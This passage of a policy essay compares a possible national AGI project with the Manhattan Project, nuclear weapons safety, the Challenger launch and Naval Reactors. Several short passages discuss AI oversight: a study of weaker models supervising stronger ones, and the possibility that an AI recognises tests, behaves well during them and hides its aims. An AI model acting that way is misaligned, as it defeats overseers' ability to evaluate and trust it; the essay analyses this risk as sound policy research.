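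Even if Compton never set it, the limit is useful for thinking about how much risk a project should accept. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to about 6,900 expected deaths. The Second World War killed at least 60 million people in six years, or about 27,000 a day. By this count, a bomb that shortened the war by six hours would have been worth the risk. Few people would accept that conclusion. The count leaves out everyone who would have been born later, and nobody outside the project had a say in whether to take the risk.

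### When the argument itself may be wrong

Bethe's reply to Dudley assumes that the physicists had made no serious mistake. In a 2010 paper called *Probing the Improbable*, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg point out that a safety argument can fail because of a wrong theory, a poor model or a slip in the arithmetic. They wrote it partly in response to the safety reviews for particle colliders. The full risk is

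(chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

Suppose the ignition argument, if sound, reduces the risk to zero, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is flawed, and a 1 in 100 chance of disaster if it is. The total risk is then 10 in a million, more than three times Compton's supposed limit. To stay below the limit, the chance of a flaw would have to be less than 3 in 10,000. A calculated risk can therefore be far lower than anyone's confidence in the calculation would justify.

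Both probabilities in this example are invented, and Bethe could reasonably have put them much lower. Several very good physicists had looked for a mistake, and the margin at realistic temperatures was so large that a small error would not have mattered. In *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, Horgan writes that he would trust Bethe as much as any physicist he has interviewed to do a calculation on which the fate of the world depended. But the checkers had similar training and used similar assumptions, so a second check was worth less than one from someone with a different approach.

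The physicists did overlook one effect. Neutrons from a nuclear explosion turn some of the nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14. Wiescher and Langanke report that by the 1960s, bomb tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. This effect was unrelated to ignition, but it shows that the physicists' list of relevant reactions was incomplete.

A similar omission did far more harm in 1954. On 1 March, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 5 or 6 megatons, but it released 15. They had counted on only one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, lithium-6, to produce the tritium that fuels fusion. They had treated the other form, lithium-7, as nearly inert, although it made up more than half of the lithium. Fast neutrons broke up the lithium-7 as well, producing far more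 tritium than expected.

Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. All 23 of its crew developed radiation sickness, and one died that September. The US Navy took two or three days to evacuate more than 200 islanders. The size of the explosion was only part of the reason for the exposure. The commanders also went ahead with the test after learning that the winds were becoming less favourable.

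Ord observes in *The Precipice* (2020) that physicists got one of the period's two major thermonuclear calculations right and the other wrong. Two cases are too few to give an error rate, and Castle Bravo's designers were trying to predict a yield, whereas Konopinski and his colleagues had deliberately assumed the worst. But Castle Bravo's designers worked for the same government, with ample money and more experience than anyone had in 1945, and they were still wrong by a factor of about 2.5. An error that large would have exceeded the ignition report's lowest safety factor, though not its margin at the temperatures real bombs reach.

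### Fallout, warnings and the date of the test

The ignition check briefly took a few physicists away from other work. Protecting the people of New Mexico from fallout (the radioactive dust a nuclear explosion leaves behind) would have made the project less secret and probably slower.

The Manhattan Project's leaders knew about the danger of fallout from the Trinity test. In the spring of 1945, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, two scientists at Los Alamos, warned that the cloud could drop dangerous amounts of radioactive material far from the test site. When the physician James Nolan brought a safety plan to General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, Groves worried about secrecy and asked whether Nolan was a propagandist for the Hearst newspapers. He then approved a plan. Monitors with radiation counters followed the cloud, and about 150 soldiers waited with vehicles in case they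 had to evacuate nearby ranches and towns.

The army told local people nothing before the test and evacuated nobody afterwards. Its cover story was that an ammunition store had exploded. The fallout was heaviest about 20 miles north-east of the explosion, where monitors at one spot measured levels likely to cause serious illness. Few places had monitors. Five days after the test, the project's chief medical officer, Stafford Warren, told Groves that the dust had been a very serious hazard over a band almost 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. He recommended holding any later test of that size at least 150 miles from where people lived.

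Politics influenced the date, because President Truman was about to meet Stalin and Churchill at Potsdam, in Germany, and wanted to know whether the bomb worked. The project's meteorologist, Jack Hubbard, preferred a date later that week. He expected thunderstorms on 16 July, and rain could have washed the radioactive dust down onto nearby towns. Groves and Oppenheimer were very reluctant to wait several days, but when storms arrived that night, they postponed the test from 4:00 to 5:30 in the morning to wait for safer weather.

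A 2010 study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that radiation in some public areas after the test reached about 10,000 times the level now allowed. It also found that nobody had properly estimated the doses people received from contaminated food, milk and rainwater. Later studies suggest that the fallout probably caused several hundred cancers. These estimates are uncertain because there were so few measurements, and they don't settle whether the test also caused the infant deaths that many families remember. In 1990, Congress set up a compensation scheme for people living downwind of the later Nevada tests, but did not extend it to those downwind of Trinity until 2025.

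The Manhattan Project did most for safety when precautions interfered little with its main aims. It calculated the risk of igniting the atmosphere and chose a thinly populated desert site, which also helped keep the test secret. It did not warn the public or postpone the test, which would have conflicted with those aims.

Compton had made a similar choice in 1942, only months after the meeting in Michigan, when he exposed Chicago to some risk to avoid a short delay. He had planned to build the first nuclear reactor in a forest outside the city, but a labour dispute held up construction. He let Fermi assemble it in a squash court at the University of Chicago, in the middle of the city, and did not ask the university's president, because he thought the president would have to refuse. Fermi had good reasons to believe he could control the reaction, and he was right.

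### The accident record

The project protected its own workers better than most employers did. Between January 1943 and June 1945, it recorded 62 deaths and 3,879 disabling injuries, a rate about 62% below that of private industry. The National Safety Council gave it an award. This is some of the best evidence that a hurried and secret state programme can take safety seriously.

But workplace safety also helped the project finish on time. A fire in a plutonium plant would have stopped production as well as hurt people, so managers had little reason to choose between speed and safety. The figures also leave out illnesses that radiation might cause decades later.

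The scientists at Los Alamos were less careful in some of their own experiments. In August 1945, Harry Daghlian was working alone with a plutonium core when he dropped a metal brick onto it and briefly set off a chain reaction. He died 25 days later. In May 1946, Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold apart two parts of an assembly around the same core when the screwdriver slipped. He died nine days later. The laboratory stopped allowing such experiments to be done by hand only after this second accident, and began to run them by remote control. The war had been over for nine months, so wartime urgency can't fully explain the delay.

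### Work after Germany's defeat

Many of the scientists had joined the project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. But the German army had given its bomb work a lower priority in 1942, as Richard Rhodes explains in his introduction to Serber (1992), *The Los Alamos Primer*. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had captured documents showing that Germany was far from having a bomb. Germany surrendered in May 1945.

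In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader whose only rival drops out can be completely safe and still win. The Manhattan Project instead sped up after its rival, Germany, surrendered. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the laboratory never worked harder to speed up than between that surrender and the use of the bomb. Rhodes writes that in those last months only a few people questioned whether to use it.

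The project's leaders had other reasons to hurry. Many people were still dying in the war against Japan, and Truman's advisers expected heavy losses from an invasion. Some American leaders also hoped to end the war before the Soviet Union joined the fighting in Asia. An AGI project whose main rival gave up might also find new reasons to hurry, such as curing diseases or winning a war, and some of those reasons might be good.

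Historians usually describe Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, as the only scientist who left the project on grounds of conscience before the bomb was finished. He had joined because of the German threat, and at a dinner in March 1944 he was shocked to hear Groves say that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. When he learned late that year that Germany had given up its programme, he asked to leave. Security officers produced a file of spying allegations against him. He refuted them, but he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was going.

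In a 1985 essay, Rotblat wrote that the most common reason colleagues gave for staying was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others hoped to save American lives, or feared that leaving would harm their careers. These motives don't depend on profit, and each could keep people working on a public AGI project after its original purpose had gone.

### A willingness that nobody tested

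The ignition episode is good evidence that a state project will investigate an apocalyptic danger when a respected insider raises it. Oppenheimer did not dismiss Teller's idea, and Bethe and Konopinski were very well qualified to check it. Oppenheimer had also persuaded the army to allow open discussion within the laboratory, so they could talk about it with colleagues.

The episode is much weaker evidence that a state would stop. Bethe's first answer was reassuring, so nobody had to act on a bad one. Suppose he had found a 1 in 10,000 chance of ignition. The limit Buck attributes to Compton would have required the project to end. But its leaders would have had strong reasons to look for errors in Bethe's work, and Groves might have kept asking for new calculations while the factories continued to produce plutonium. Compton might well have kept his word, but his superiors might have overruled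 him.

Germany's leaders heard of a similar fear. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without limit, and didn't get a definite answer. Speer later wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the prospect. But Germany abandoned its bomb because its scientists doubted they could build one in time to affect the war, not because of this fear. So neither the American nor the German government ever had to decide whether to pursue a weapon that it thought it could build but that carried a serious chance of destroying the world.

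### The "Compton constant"

In 2025 Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns for limits on advanced AI, proposed that AI companies do a calculation like the one before Trinity. They would estimate a "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of a very powerful AI system, which he put at about 90%. He argued that if several companies agreed on a figure, governments might find the political will to agree on safety rules.

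Joshua Engels, Tegmark and two colleagues tried to quantify part of the problem in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They had weaker AI models supervise stronger ones in several games, including one where the supervisor looked for malicious code hidden in a program and another where it judged a debate. They measured skill with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and estimated how often supervision would succeed across a 400-point gap. In chess, the stronger player would expect to score about 91% across that gap. The estimated success rates for supervision ranged from 52% in the debate game to about 9% in a war game, and fell further for larger gaps.

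These figures are not chances of human extinction, because a failure in one of the games would lead to disaster only if the stronger system were hostile, its developers had no other working safeguards, and it had the means to do enormous harm. Researchers might also improve the methods. But even a much more optimistic estimate would be far above the limit in Buck's article. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is over 30,000 times that limit.

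Much of the difference comes from how well the underlying science is understood. Bethe was working with electrical forces that physicists understood extremely well. Konopinski and his colleagues could assign each unknown quantity the worst value that theory allowed and still get a reassuring answer. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a system's goals develop, so if they assume the worst about each unknown, they usually conclude that disaster is possible. A Compton constant for AI would therefore mostly reflect expert opinion, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's warning about flawed arguments would apply especially to a low figure.

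Still, publishing a risk estimate would be useful. A developer that put the risk at 5% would have to explain why it was continuing, and outsiders could examine its reasoning. A government could require private labs to provide an estimate before they train a model. A government running its own project would also have to decide who could order a halt if the estimate was too high, a question nobody had settled in 1945.

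### How far AI resembles the bomb

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are now common in Washington. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that these comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. A nuclear weapon stays under a state's control, whereas an AI company can release a model to the public. Using a nuclear weapon kills people directly, but much of the harm from a model comes after its release, when other people misuse it. A project that copied the wartime programme might therefore guard its models well but think too little about what happens after release.

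Gibbons does find the comparison useful as a warning about individual power. The US president alone can order a nuclear attack, and the heads of a few AI companies can decide to release models that might eventually harm millions of people. A national project would take those decisions away from the companies but might leave them to the president, and most Americans are already uneasy about the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons.

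Another difference is that an AI system might recognize a test, behave well during it, and behave badly afterwards, so a good result is less reassuring than it would be for a bomb. But AI developers can learn from many smaller systems before they build a very dangerous one, and some of those systems have already caused alarming but limited incidents. The physicists had no such warnings about igniting the atmosphere and had to rely on calculations.

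The fallout from Trinity may be the better guide to how a national AGI project would behave. The test's planners had a credible warning of harm to people outside the project, and taking precautions would have meant giving up secrecy and delaying the test by several days. An AGI project director who learned that a new model might be unsafe would face a similar choice, though the delay would probably be months.

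## How later government programmes paid for safety

The Trinity test involved a single wartime decision, but a national AGI project would have to make sacrifices for safety year after year, through changes of leadership and long periods in which nothing went wrong. The American nuclear arsenal, the space shuttle and the Navy's reactors are closer comparisons. Taxpayers funded all three for decades, none had to make a profit, and in each, safety required managers to give up something they badly wanted.

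### Safer nuclear weapons

In most nuclear weapons, a shell of ordinary high explosive surrounds a plutonium core and has to go off on all sides at once to compress it. A fire or a crash is more likely to set off the explosive at one point, which compresses the core unevenly but in some designs could still cause a nuclear explosion. A weapon is one-point safe if setting off the explosive at one point almost never causes a nuclear explosion. In 1968 the US Defense Department set the limit at a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a review by three physicists under Sidney Drell.

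Making a weapon one-point safe could make it less reliable. The designers of an early warhead for the Navy's Polaris missile put a neutron-absorbing wire inside the core, with a motor to pull it out before firing. In the 1960s the Navy learned that the wire could break and stay inside, so many of the warheads, by some accounts three-quarters, might not have worked. The 1968 rule required weapons to be one-point safe without any such device.

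The requirement probably prevented disasters. A bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966, and another carrying four crashed in Greenland in 1968. The high explosive in two of the bombs in Spain and all four in Greenland went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

A second danger was that a fire or crash might send current to the detonators and set off the weapon as designed. In 1972, engineers at Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, developed a system that seals the firing circuit behind two switches called strong links. One closes only when an operator enters a code, and the other only when the weapon senses the right kind of flight. Each has at most about a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in an accident, so if they fail independently, the chance that both fail is about one in a million. But if a very hot fire made both fail together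 in one accident in 100,000, the total risk would be 11 times as high. The engineers therefore added a weak link, a part that the weapon needs to fire and that fails at a lower temperature than the strong links.

Drell's panel called this system relatively simple and inexpensive, but by 1990, 13 years after the first weapon with it entered service, only 52% of the stockpile had it. An earlier presidential task group found it "distressing" that the government had identified safety improvements for the stockpile in 1973 but didn't start modifying weapons until 1984. Modifications and new weapons shared a budget, and new weapons had priority.

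In *Command and Control* (2013), the journalist Eric Schlosser tells much of this story through Bob Peurifoy, a Sandia engineer who spent years trying to persuade the Pentagon to modify or retire older weapons. One of the worst was the SRAM-A, a short-range missile carried on bombers kept ready to take off at short notice. Officials had heard warnings since 1974 that a fire on the plane might scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missiles off these bombers in June 1990, soon after the problem became public.

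### What insensitive explosives cost

Weapons designers could also replace the high explosive with one that is very hard to set off by accident. The House Armed Services Committee panel puts the impact speed needed to detonate ordinary high explosive at about 100 miles an hour, and the speed for the insensitive kind at 1,200 to 1,300. The insensitive kind has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead needs more of it and becomes heavier and bulkier. Insensitive explosive first entered the stockpile in 1979, and 25% of weapons had it at the start of 1990.

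The Navy faced this choice in 1983 with the W88, a warhead for its new Trident II submarine missile. Using insensitive explosive would have meant carrying seven warheads per missile instead of the planned eight, modestly reducing their power, or giving up about 10% of the missile's range. The Navy chose the ordinary explosive. For the missile's third stage, which was close to the warheads, it also chose a fuel that could detonate, because a safer one would have shortened the range by up to 4%.

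The officials who made this decision cared about safety, but they thought the risk was very small because the missiles would be kept at sea or on isolated bases. The panel pointed out in 1990 that nobody had the data for a credible estimate of the risk, and that new three-dimensional computer models had shown some warheads to be more dangerous than people had believed. That May, the Los Angeles Times (1990) quoted Cheney as calling the W88 safe "when properly and safely deployed". The W88 still uses ordinary high explosive. When the explosive aged, the government replaced it with more of the same kind, completing the first refurbished warhead in 2021.

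According to *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, written in the mid-1990s by the Los Alamos Study Group, an advocacy group, most of the panel's concerns had been resolved by then, partly because the government had retired older weapons. After the Cold War, the military needed fewer warheads, so it gave up much less by retiring the dangerous ones.

### Locks and the fear of not being able to fire

Permissive action links are electronic locks that keep a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. President Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962, when some of those weapons were on allied aircraft under very light American guard. Many commanders disliked the locks because a fault or a lost code could leave them unable to fire in a war.

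The armed services could obey such an order without accepting its purpose. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for the Air Force's Minuteman missiles, wrote in 2004 that the code for unlocking them had been eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force later denied it. The Navy resisted locks on submarine missiles because a submarine might lose contact with its commanders in a war. As late as 1990, a submarine crew needed an order to launch but no code from outside. The Navy added such a code in the late 1990s, about 35 years after Kennedy's order.

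The organisation of safety reviews made delay easier. Drell's panel found that the service that would use the weapon always chaired the main review groups, and that most members reported to that service. Another safety committee was chaired by a one-star admiral, who could damage his career by pressing its two-star members too hard. The top nuclear weapons job at the Department of Energy, whose holder was supposed to balance the military's wishes, had been vacant or filled by a stand-in for more than three years.

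In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan studied near-accidents with nuclear weapons. He chose these weapons as a hard case for pessimists about safety, because no organisation had stronger reasons to avoid a mistake and there had never been an accidental nuclear explosion. He still found many close calls. *A civil super-Manhattan project in nuclear research* (2015) lists the causes he identified, including political infighting, organised deception and relabelling failures as successes.

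Still, no American weapon has ever accidentally produced a nuclear yield, and the panel praised the professionalism of the people who handled the weapons. The government eventually paid for most of these safety measures. It paid soonest for those that didn't affect the weapons' performance, but even then it took a decade or more.

### The Challenger launch

NASA, the US space agency, launched the shuttle *Challenger* on 28 January 1986. It broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed these joints, and rubber stiffens in the cold.

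The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the coldest temperature of any earlier launch. The forecast was far below that. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that they had done this "to accommodate a major customer".

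The shuttle contractor's profit motive worked against safety because its customer, the government, wanted to fly. NASA had promised Congress a cheap shuttle that flew often. The shuttle flew nine times in 1985, and NASA was planning for 24 flights a year by 1990. Most versions of a national AGI project would also depend on private contractors, who would know what the government, their only customer, wanted to hear.

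NASA had already accepted several short delays that month, for weather and a faulty hatch among other things. Taking the engineers' warning seriously would have meant losing more than one day, because if the shuttle could not fly below 53°F, NASA would have had trouble keeping to its winter schedule until someone redesigned the joint.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that NASA and Thiokol slowly came to accept damage to the O-rings as normal because each damaged flight returned safely. She disputes the view that managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to meet a deadline. Schedule pressure and habit may both have played a part. If Vaughan is right, a public AGI project could become reckless by getting used to small incidents, without anyone deciding to cut safety.

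### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, wrote an appendix to its report about the shuttle's reliability. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from management. At the planned rate of 24 flights a year, odds of 1 in 100 meant losing a shuttle about every four years, while odds of 1 in 100,000 meant losing one about every 4,000 years.

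Feynman checked these figures against experience. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. He thought modern care might lower the rate to about 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 100,000. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions in all and lost two, or about 1 in 68.

He also examined how managers had reassured themselves about the O-rings. On one flight, hot gas had burned a third of the way through a ring, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. But a safety factor measures how much extra load a part can bear without damage. The designers hadn't meant the rings to burn at all, so the damage meant that something was wrong. NASA assumed that the next flight would resemble the last, instead of assuming the worst as the physicists who studied atmospheric ignition had done.

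Feynman suspected that NASA exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to keep its funding, though he allowed that managers might not have been talking to their engineers. His first explanation would apply to any project that depends on a legislature for money every year. An AGI project that estimated its risk of disaster at 1 in 100 might lose its budget to one that estimated it at 1 in 100,000.

After the 1986 accident, the government spent heavily on safety. NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months and redesigned the joint. But in 2003 it lost *Columbia* in a similar way. A piece of foam hit the wing during launch, and managers dismissed the danger partly because foam had hit shuttles before. Investigators found that NASA was again under pressure to meet a deadline, this time for a section of the International Space Station.

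### Naval Reactors

The *Columbia* investigators compared NASA with Naval Reactors, a government programme with a much better safety record. Naval Reactors designs the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers and oversees their operation. By 2003, its reactors had run for more than 5,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without a reactor accident.

Admiral Hyman Rickover founded the US naval reactor programme in the late 1940s and ran it until 1982. An executive order that year, which Congress later wrote into law, gave his successors eight-year terms, far longer than most senior officers spend in one post. The director is responsible for each reactor from design to disposal, and the long term means a director can't leave problems to a successor after two years.

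The director also has technical authority over the people who operate the reactors. Rickover personally interviewed officers applying to serve on nuclear ships and rejected many of them. His office's inspectors examined crews, and a crew that failed could not operate its reactor until it had retrained, even if the fleet wanted the ship at sea. His representatives in the shipyards reported directly to him. The *Columbia* investigators also praised the office for insisting that engineers put minority opinions in writing.

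Rickover was willing to give up performance. He tried a reactor cooled by liquid sodium in one submarine, the *Seawolf*, but had it replaced with a heavier one cooled by pressurised water because the sodium system leaked and was hard to repair. The Soviet navy later built its Alfa-class submarines around compact reactors cooled by liquid metal. These submarines could travel at about 40 knots, faster than any American submarine, but the United States did not copy them.

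Reactor accidents on Soviet submarines killed eight men on the K-19 within weeks of the accident in 1961, nine on the K-27 in 1968 and ten during the refuelling of the K-431 in 1985. American and Soviet reactors both belonged to the state, powered the same kind of vessel and served the same military rivalry, so neither ownership nor competition can easily explain why the Soviet safety record was worse. The Soviet Union had less money and poorer quality control, but it also lacked an official with Rickover's power to say no.

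Naval Reactors may still have paid for safety mainly because safety served the Navy. Crews live close to the reactor, a submarine with a broken reactor is useless, and one bad accident could have closed foreign ports to every American nuclear ship. The Navy was less careful about the rest of the submarine. In 1963 the *Thresher* sank with 129 people aboard, probably after a pipe burst. The Navy responded with SUBSAFE, a strict programme for checking hulls and pipes, but postponed much of that work on another submarine, the *Scorpion*, to keep it in service. The *Scorpion* sank in 1968 with 99 people aboard, and nobody knows whether the postponed work would have saved it.

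The arrangement also gave one man an unusual amount of power. Rickover kept his post for decades by cultivating friends in Congress, and the Navy censured him in 1985 for accepting gifts from a contractor. This would be much more worrying in someone who controlled an AGI, though it may be tolerable in someone who runs a submarine reactor programme.

### Public and private facilities compared

Famous programmes may be unusual, so it helps to compare many ordinary facilities. Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, studied whether public bodies obey two American environmental laws as well as companies do. Their Clean Air Act data covered 3,102 power plants (11% government-owned) and 1,009 hospitals (18% government-owned) from 2000 to 2011. Their Safe Drinking Water Act data covered 4,277 water utilities (89% government-owned) from 2010 to 2013. They adjusted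 for factors such as size, earlier violations and local poverty.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Air: any violation in a year | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| Air: high-priority violation in a year | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Water: health violations | About 14% more | Yes |
| Water: testing and reporting violations | About 29% more | Yes |
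| Air: any punishment after a violation | About 1% less likely | No |
| Air: a fine after a violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Water: formal enforcement after a violation | About 3 percentage points less likely | No |

The public facilities did worse on all four measures of compliance, but the differences are smaller than the percentages may suggest. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke the air rules in a given year, and public ownership added roughly one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large polluter, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The evidence on punishment is weaker, since only one of the three results is clear. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky warned against simplistic conclusions.

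Local governments owned most of the public power plants and water utilities, and Konisky and Teodoro's explanation is partly that they struggle to raise money for compliance. A town council has to persuade voters to accept higher water bills, while a private utility can often pass the cost on to its customers. A national AGI project with the president's support might not have this problem, at least in its first years.

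A second study, *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011), examined nuclear plants that became more exposed to the market. From the late 1990s, many American states deregulated electricity, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent producers. The utilities had been able to charge prices that covered their costs, but the new owners had to sell power at the market price, and some policymakers feared that they would neglect safety.

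*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared how safety changed at the reactors that were sold with how it changed over the same period at those that were not. This removes nationwide trends and permanent differences between the two groups. Hausman found that safety improved after the sales, even though the reactors produced more electricity. Her measures included unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare.

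Hausman (2014) suggests a reason in a summary for a general audience. A reactor is cheap to run once built, so each day of an unplanned shutdown costs its owner a lot of profit. Utilities lost less under the old system. She stresses that this incentive works only if a strong regulator can close an unsafe plant, because the owner's liability for a catastrophe is limited. Her measures also can't directly show whether the chance of a catastrophe changed.

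The improvement itself is in doubt. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis for unplanned emergency shutdowns, corrected what they considered errors in data and method, and found a much smaller effect. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. But they did not find the drop in safety that critics of the profit motive had predicted from the sales.

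This study doesn't compare public owners with private ones. Most of the sellers were also private companies, with regulated prices. The study is better evidence that market pressure and safety can coexist when an outside authority can shut the plant down. It is weak evidence about AI labs, which have no such regulator and may lose very little revenue from a dangerous flaw if the product keeps working.

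### When the government has to punish itself

A regulator's threats are weaker against another part of the government than against a company. When a public body is fined, the money comes from the taxpayers the regulator is meant to protect rather than from shareholders. A regulator can also threaten to take away a company's licence and let a competitor replace it, but Konisky and Teodoro point out that the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly threaten to put the US Navy out of business.

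Public bodies also have allies who can change the rules for them. In the 1970s the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, was building the Tellico Dam in the habitat of an endangered fish. The Supreme Court ruled against the dam in 1978, but Congress exempted the dam from the law the next year. A company can also lobby for an exemption, but it can less easily claim that its project is government policy.

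Nuclear weapons factories had some of the worst problems of this kind. In 1989 the FBI raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium cores, over suspected environmental crimes. Rockwell, the company that ran it for the Department of Energy, pleaded guilty and paid $18.5 million. Prosecutors charged nobody at the department, which owned the plant and supervised the work.

The department had a safety office, but *Hazards Ahead*, a 1993 study of the weapons-site clean-up by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, found that the office had too few qualified staff in the field and could not directly enforce health and safety orders. The office had to rely on its influence with the managers it oversaw.

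Outside enforcement was also difficult. The Justice Department has long held that one federal agency can't sue another, because both answer to the president. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not fine the federal government for past violations of hazardous-waste law. Congress changed the law within months to allow such fines. So a legislature can make a government answerable to outside regulators, though here that came about 16 years after the main hazardous-waste law was passed. Any part of government overseeing an AGI project would also need enough expertise to tell when the project was breaking the rules.

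### Why Naval Reactors did better

Naval Reactors' good safety record is hard to attribute to money, because the weapons programme was also very well funded. The two differed more in who could delay the work. The director of Naval Reactors could keep a ship in port on technical grounds. At NASA, engineers could warn managers but could not stop the Challenger launch. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later said that they had been asked to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe. For nuclear weapons, Drell's panel recommended that in any dispute the burden of proof should fall on those who said the system was safe.

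Safety measures were also easier to adopt at the start of a programme. Rickover built his standards into the Navy's first nuclear submarines, so captains never had to give up a faster or lighter reactor that they already relied on. Weapons engineers usually had to ask the military to spend more and accept lower performance after it had made its plans, and NASA would have had to ground a working shuttle. Safety measures will probably be easier to get into an AGI project's founding rules than to add once its leaders have a powerful model and a date for the next one.

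The programmes also faced different pressures to deliver. The shuttle had a public launch schedule and the missile had a required range, so a safety measure that delayed launches or reduced range produced an immediate, measurable loss. For Naval Reactors, a reactor that failed in the middle of the Atlantic was a military failure as well as a safety failure. An AGI project would be more like Naval Reactors if its sponsors could not use a system until they knew it was under control, and more like NASA if they could show it off as soon as it worked.

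### How well the lesson carries over to AGI

People remember these programmes because they went very badly wrong or unusually well, so these cases show that public bodies are capable of both, but not how often each happens. There is also no private nuclear arsenal to compare with the public one. A company selling warheads might have been much less safe, or its insurers might have demanded insensitive explosives in 1979.

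Naval Reactors worked with a fairly stable technology. After the *Seawolf*, it spent decades improving one basic type of reactor, and it could run a full-size prototype on land before sending a new design to sea. By contrast, each new frontier AI model may have abilities that the previous one lacked, so rules written for one could be out of date for the next. But reactor technology was also new when Rickover started, and he was strictest then.

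Engineers in the other programmes could usually see the harm and repair its cause. They recovered burned O-rings from the sea after earlier shuttle flights, and a radiation counter can find a leak too small to hurt anyone. Some AI failures are just as visible, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, but a model that hides its aims during tests may leave no evidence. This difference makes Naval Reactors a less reassuring precedent, because its methods depended on good measurements. It does not excuse NASA, whose managers had the burned rings as evidence and flew anyway.

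## Secrecy, outside scrutiny and the power to stop a project

A national AGI project would probably be secret, as the Manhattan Project was and the Navy's reactor programme largely is. Secrecy could make the project safer by keeping its work from rivals, which would protect its lead and the time that lead gives it to work on safety. But the guards and clearances that stop spies also keep out honest critics, and rules against sharing information make it harder for staff to notice one another's mistakes.

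### Theft and the lead

The most valuable thing a spy could take is a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them gets the finished model without paying for the training or waiting for it. The project would keep its staff, chips and know-how, so it could still build the next model first, but it would lose its lead on the current one.

A project might not know whether a rival has stolen its model. Suppose it is six months ahead and sees a one-in-three chance that a rival has copied its newest model. Its expected lead is four months, but its real lead is either six months or almost nothing. If the director assumes there was a theft, the project may cut safety work when no rival is close. If the director assumes there wasn't, it may spend four months on tests while the rival is already using the same model.

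In their Forethought note, Hadshar and Davidson give reasons why one project should be harder to steal from than several companies. It would have fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to guard. It could use the government's best protection, and it would have more money for security than any single company.

They also explain why this advantage might disappear. A single project would be a more tempting target, so foreign spies might attack it harder and sooner, before its defences were ready. It might have so many employees and buildings that it offered more ways in than the separate labs did. The government could also protect several labs, or set strict standards and leave the companies to meet them, which they might well do with so much money at stake.

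Hadshar and Davidson don't know how these effects would balance out. They expect centralisation to protect better against weaker thieves than against China, which is very capable and would have an even stronger motive to steal. This weakens the safety argument, because the time a leader can spare for safety depends on its most capable rival.

The Manhattan Project hid its work from most Americans but not from the Soviet Union. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman remembers borrowing a car from Klaus Fuchs, a friend in his dormitory who was using it to take secrets to Santa Fe. Fuchs was a physicist with a clearance, so he had authorized access to the laboratory. The open discussion that Oppenheimer had won for Los Alamos let the physicists check one another's ignition calculations, but it also helped Fuchs learn how the bomb worked. Keeping an AGI project's teams apart would limit how much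 one spy could steal, but it would also make it harder for a careful engineer to notice problems.

### The boxes at Oak Ridge

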